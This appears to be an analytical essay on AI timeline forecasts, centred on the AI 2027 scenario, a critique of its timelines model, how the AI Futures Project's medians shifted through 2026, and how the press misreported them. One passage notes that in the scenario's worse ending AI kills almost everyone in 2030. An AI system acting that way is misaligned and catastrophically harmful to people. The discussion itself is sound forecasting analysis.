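Every added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If one of the ten has only a 15% chance, like the AI's specific goals in *AI 2027*, the chance of all ten falls to 2%.

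Lifland accepts that many of the details are unlikely, but so is any detailed account of the future, including the one that turns out to be right. He sees a forecast as depending on how many steps its main conclusion needs. If superintelligence in 2027 depended on only three of the ten steps, its chance would be at least 51%. This reply is sound, but it leaves open which steps are necessary, and that is seldom clear from a story. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the problem and uses footnotes and supplements to indicate how confident it is in each part.

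Readers may also believe a story because it is easy to picture. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic, and AI Futures Project warns that it affects writers too. Lifland says the team chose to write a scenario partly because it feels more real than an abstract argument, and critics worry about that same effect. The team replies that concrete predictions let others check who was right, and that writing a story exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a vague argument. But readers form their opinions long before anyone can grade the predictions. Writing several scenarios with different outcomes, as AI Futures Project recommends, would reduce the problem more than writing one.

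### The dispute over the timelines model

In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model behind the scenario's dates. In one version of the model, AI's time horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. At that rate, infinitely many doublings take a total of 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value.

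This has strange implications. If AI had started with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, it would need about 36 doublings, taking 44 months, to reach 15 minutes. All the remaining doublings, to a year, a century and beyond, would take one more month. The critic also objected that the modellers had chosen the 10% figure without good evidence and had at first included no uncertainty about it.

A reasonable argument supports some curve of this kind. An AI that can do everything people can, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually rise faster than an exponential. But this doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025, or that 10% was the right rate. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, and the team later replaced it.

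The published graph of the model also contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the actual model.

The critique seriously weakens the model as support for a 2027 date, but it does not show that the date is wrong. The date was not based on the model alone. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and Lifland's own was 2030 because he expected the model to have unknown flaws. The case for 2027 now depends much more on METR's findings at Anthropic.

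### What a slow scenario would have to explain

A fast scenario can leave much of the world as it is. *AI 2027* reaches superintelligence within 33 months, during one American presidency and mostly with chips from existing factories. A scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 without a deliberate slowdown has to cover more than 13 years and at least three presidential elections. If a given kind of shock has a 3% chance of happening each month, the scenario should also include four or five such shocks.

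Anyone writing a slow scenario would have to say which limit slows the growth of compute, when, and why AI's revenue does not remove it. They would also have to explain why better algorithms fail to make up the difference. In Kwa's model, AI automates 99% of AI research by late 2032, so a slow scenario must either explain why that does not happen or describe what enormous numbers of automated researchers do for the next eight years without reaching superintelligence. Existing AI would become very cheap, and the writer would have to decide how that affects jobs and politics. The scenario would also need to explain why governments do not step in, since otherwise it would become a story of deliberate delay.

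"Plateau" does part of this by stating its assumptions openly: more compute brings little improvement, agents fail at long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and funding dries up. But both endings stop in 2029 without superintelligence, so the story explains why progress stalls but not how superintelligence later arrives in 2040. Its predictions have also been less accurate than those of *AI 2027* so far. In the story, a shortage of investment is holding back larger models by late 2026, but in reality investment in data centres is still rising quickly.

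*AI 2040* describes the 2030s in detail, but in that scenario governments hold AI back. AI Futures Project has offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027* and lists earlier scenarios that would have qualified, including *A History of The Future*. Erdil's forecast would be a good basis for a slow scenario because he has already estimated how revenue and computing power might grow. The writer would have to choose the branch in which automated research does not take off in the next three years and explain why.

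## How uncertainty is stated and misread

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its writers' mode for AGI, meaning the single most likely year, but they thought AGI would probably arrive later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to a history of their forecasts that AI Futures Project published in January 2026. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander told readers to think of the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was about a four in five chance of events going more slowly.

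The 2027 date was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, Lifland told AXRP. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 about two months before publication. The team kept 2027 partly to avoid rewriting, but Alexander points out that it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, or mode. The scenario's introduction called it a "best guess", which is easy to read as what the team thought would probably happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note about the mode in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

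The mode, median and mean of a forecast can be many years apart. Suppose a forecaster considers ten equally likely futures in which a milestone arrives in 2027, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035, 2041, 2055 and 2086. The mode is 2027, although the chance of arrival that year is only 20%. The median is the end of 2030, when half of the futures have reached the milestone. The mean is 2039, because a few very late dates pull it up. A story in which the milestone arrives in 2027 would describe the most likely year and still be faster than 80% of the futures, so the title of *AI 2027* and Alexander's description of it are compatible.

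If 2027 passes without the milestone, the forecaster drops the first two futures and keeps the other eight. The median moves to the end of 2032 and the mean to 2042, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else. Later forecasts also tend to be vaguer. An AI Futures Project author told a reader that signs of slow progress may leave a forecaster less certain than before. The remaining probability spreads over more years, when compute and staff will probably be growing more slowly.

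### Kokotajlo's median since 2022

The table shows one forecaster's median over almost five years. Where a forecast has a year but no month, the table uses the middle of that year, as AI Futures Project does.

| Forecast made | Median | Milestone | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 2029 | AGI | 7.5 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | AGI | 4.5 |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs | 3.5 |
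| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI | 2.5 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI | 3.5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion | 3 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI | 4.5 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | AGI | 4.5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI | 5 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | TED-AI | 3 |
| August 2026 | Early 2029 or sooner | TED-AI | Under 2.5 |
| November 2026 | Probably late 2027 | TED-AI | About 1 |

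Before 2026, Kokotajlo mostly gave dates for AGI without formally defining it, and AI Futures Project treats them as roughly equivalent to dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The last three rows are inferences. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their TED-AI medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half. The August figure comes from a reader's comment on that month's update. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave only a range for the whole group, 35–65% before 2028. However, Kokotajlo has usually had the group's shortest timelines and has since said he expects superintelligence in 2027.

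Kokotajlo explained several of these changes when he made them. In February 2025 he attributed a change to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that AI would still have several gaps to cross after mastering the benchmarks. By that November, progress had been slower than in his scenario. Then coding agents improved faster than he expected. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release.

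The date in the last row is close to the one from December 2022, but the earlier forecast left four and a half years for progress to speed up or stall, and the later one leaves about one. The time remaining also shows the swings more clearly than the date does. The time remaining doubled during 2025, from two and a half years to five, then fell by nearly four years in the ten months to November 2026.

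### How the press reported the longer dates

In January 2026 several publications reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of a Guardian story, begins by reporting that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gives the new date as 2030. According to *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), in the business magazine Inc, Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027 and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

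The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later. His median had shifted by about two and a half years since April 2025. But the Inc article got both the original and revised dates wrong. AI kills almost everyone in 2030 in the scenario's worse ending, and its authors never claimed to be confident of that. In January 2026, Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder (AC) in late 2029 and a takeoff of about a year and a half, which puts superintelligence around mid-2031.

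AI Futures Project published corrections later that month. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were confident of 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old most likely year with the new model's output, although the two measured different things. They had also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when it came from Lifland's settings. Comparing Kokotajlo's most likely year from April 2025 with Lifland's median from January 2026 gives a delay of about eight years, but Kokotajlo's own median had moved by two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half.

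The website's date came from a single run with every setting at its median value, not from the median of many runs, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose a project has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a run at median settings takes four. But the nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median total is ten. A person who plans each stage separately, or writes a scenario one step at a time, can underestimate the total for the same reason.

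The AI Futures Project accepted some responsibility for the confusion because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new modes. The website stated whose settings it used, but the group still changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

### Reading "2040" as a forecast

Verbs such as "delays" and "pushes back" make a forecaster sound like someone who controls the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the introduction to *AI 2027* that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy. *AI 2040* has the same form of title but is mainly a recommendation. Its authors want governments to delay superintelligence, so such verbs would be closer to the truth there.

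The group's forecasts had been getting earlier for months when *AI 2040* came out in July 2026, but a person who saw only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could conclude that the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back 13 years in 15 months. People who follow the group closely seem to understand that the date in the newer title is not a forecast. One commenter on the August update by Lifland and colleagues called *AI 2040* "their Plan A slowdown scenario".

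If nobody took either paper's advice, the date in *AI 2027* would stay the same, but the date in *AI 2040* would move to 2030 or 2031. Mistaking 2040 for a forecast is the more dangerous error for a government, because officials who believed they had until 2040 would see little reason to negotiate the agreement that the date depends on.

### What a model's percentages leave out

A model's percentages cover only the uncertainty that its authors built into it. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, as AI Futures Project reports. One way to reach the same numbers is to give the model 80% of the weight and the other 20% to a slower world that it fails to describe. If AC has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 in that world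 and a 40% chance by 2035, the combined figures are:

- by January 2030: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%
- by January 2035: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

A forecaster's judgement can also move two of a model's dates in opposite directions. In January 2026, Lifland put AC about a year and a half later than the model did, but TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because he expected a faster takeoff. The gap between the two milestones was therefore about three years shorter in his forecast than in the model.

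Neither adjustment captures the disagreement between forecasters. In January, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI were four years apart. In April, both moved about a year and a half earlier. The gap stayed the same, but because both expected waits were now shorter, Lifland's went from 1.8 times Kokotajlo's to about 2.3 times. When a reader raised this in August, Lifland replied that ratios can mislead, since medians of one day and ten days would call for much the same action. But he agreed that the lack of convergence was "somewhat concerning".

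In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that when experts persistently disagree, most people should spread probability widely rather than pick a winner. For example, Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any expert, while Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Someone who trusted them equally would average the two and get more than 35%, with a good part of the remaining probability in the 2030s and 2040s. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) includes a warning against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

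In August, the agreement of three methods on the AC date left AI Futures Project "somewhat more confident", but that agreement did not test how fast AI was already accelerating research. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November.

The 4% also did not allow for the model being wrong. Suppose the authors had given a 20% chance that it was wrong, and a 25% chance of such an acceleration if so. The total would have been about 8% (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 25%), with most of it coming from the possibility that the model was wrong. Halstead had warned in August that some inputs dated from the previous December and might miss unusually fast progress in 2026, but a reader who looked only at the model's output would not have seen that warning.

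### Whether frequent revision is a good sign

Kokotajlo changed his median at least seven times between January 2025 and November 2026, by about a year on average. Forecasts should change when evidence arrives, but the forecaster should not be able to predict the direction. Suppose someone gives the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 40% chance of arriving before 2028, and an outside assessment due next week is equally likely to be alarming or reassuring. If an alarming result would raise the forecast to 60%, a reassuring one has to lower it to 20%. If a reassuring result would instead leave it at 40%, the forecast should already be 50%.

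Tadepalli suspects something like this in the reaction to METR's report, and calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people posted that the findings had made them feel physically ill. Evidence for later dates came out the same autumn, including OpenAI's survey of its researchers and Naam's comparison of benchmarks with companies' internal data. Yet Patel, Sentinel and the AI Futures Project all moved their dates earlier.

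Surprising results deserve larger updates, so a large reaction to one report does not prove bias. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 30% chance and thinks there is a 4% chance of a result that would raise it to 60%. If that result does not appear, the 30% should fall only to about 29%. Forecasters who would have barely changed their estimates after an unsurprising METR report could still be right to react strongly to the real one. A fairer test of bias is whether they react as strongly to equally surprising evidence of slow progress.

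The AI Futures Project does fairly well on this test, since it moved its dates later through most of 2025. Others also moved theirs later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes a move away from very short timelines. It estimates that, with time horizons doubling every 170 days, AI that could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability was still four years away. These revisions were not independent, however, because Kokotajlo reported his later median in August 2025 after a conversation with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt.

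Other details suggest that forecasts are unstable. In August 2026 Lifland's median for AC was January 2030. By November he thought SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027, so his AC date must have moved at least two years earlier in under three months. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved his AGI median to 2038 by January 2024 and then to 2035. He thinks the second change came partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. In the discussion of the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster described their own views, corrected the description after checking the numbers, and admitted that the views "aren't that stable on reflection".

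People may also cite evidence selectively. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* approves of METR's research but suggests that people kept citing METR's time horizon graph because most other methods gave later dates.

Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks many of the November updates were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. The longer record supports him. Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. A graph in *Broad Timelines* shows that within five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five. When forecasts move in one direction for that long, people are probably reacting too slowly at each step.

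The shift also extends beyond a small circle of AI safety researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Most of the AI Futures Project's recent revisions followed evidence that others can examine, and the revisions went in both directions, so they look more like responses to evidence than random changes. But they have been large enough that anyone planning around the group's latest date should expect it to change again within months.

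### What a clear forecast states

Lifland's percentiles for the AC milestone run from June 2027 to October 2070, which covers enough of the distribution to show its long tail. To be a clear forecast, they also need their date, 16 August 2026, and the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The date matters because his view was very different twelve weeks later.

Words convey probabilities less precisely than percentages do. The November statement that SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027 could mean a probability of 55% or 85%. A reader of the AI Futures Project's January corrections suggested that forecasters use a fixed vocabulary in which each expression stands for a known range of probabilities.

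A clear forecast also states what would change it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes counting Anthropic's prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to do several things, including automating all or virtually all AI research. Anthropic employees could judge this fairly easily, but outsiders might have to wait if the most powerful models stayed inside the company.

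The November forecast for 2027 can be checked earlier. By May 2027, AI's speed-up of Anthropic's progress will rise from 1.7 to 2.2 if it keeps rising linearly, or to about 3.5 if AI's contribution keeps growing exponentially. A new measurement of 1.7 or less should move the forecast later.

Whether TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 will be a stronger test, though not a decisive one. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 65% chance and another gives it 10%. If it does not arrive, the odds should shift towards the second forecaster by a factor of about 2.6, because the second gave that outcome a 90% chance and the first gave it 35%. If it does arrive, the odds should shift towards the first by a factor of 6.5.
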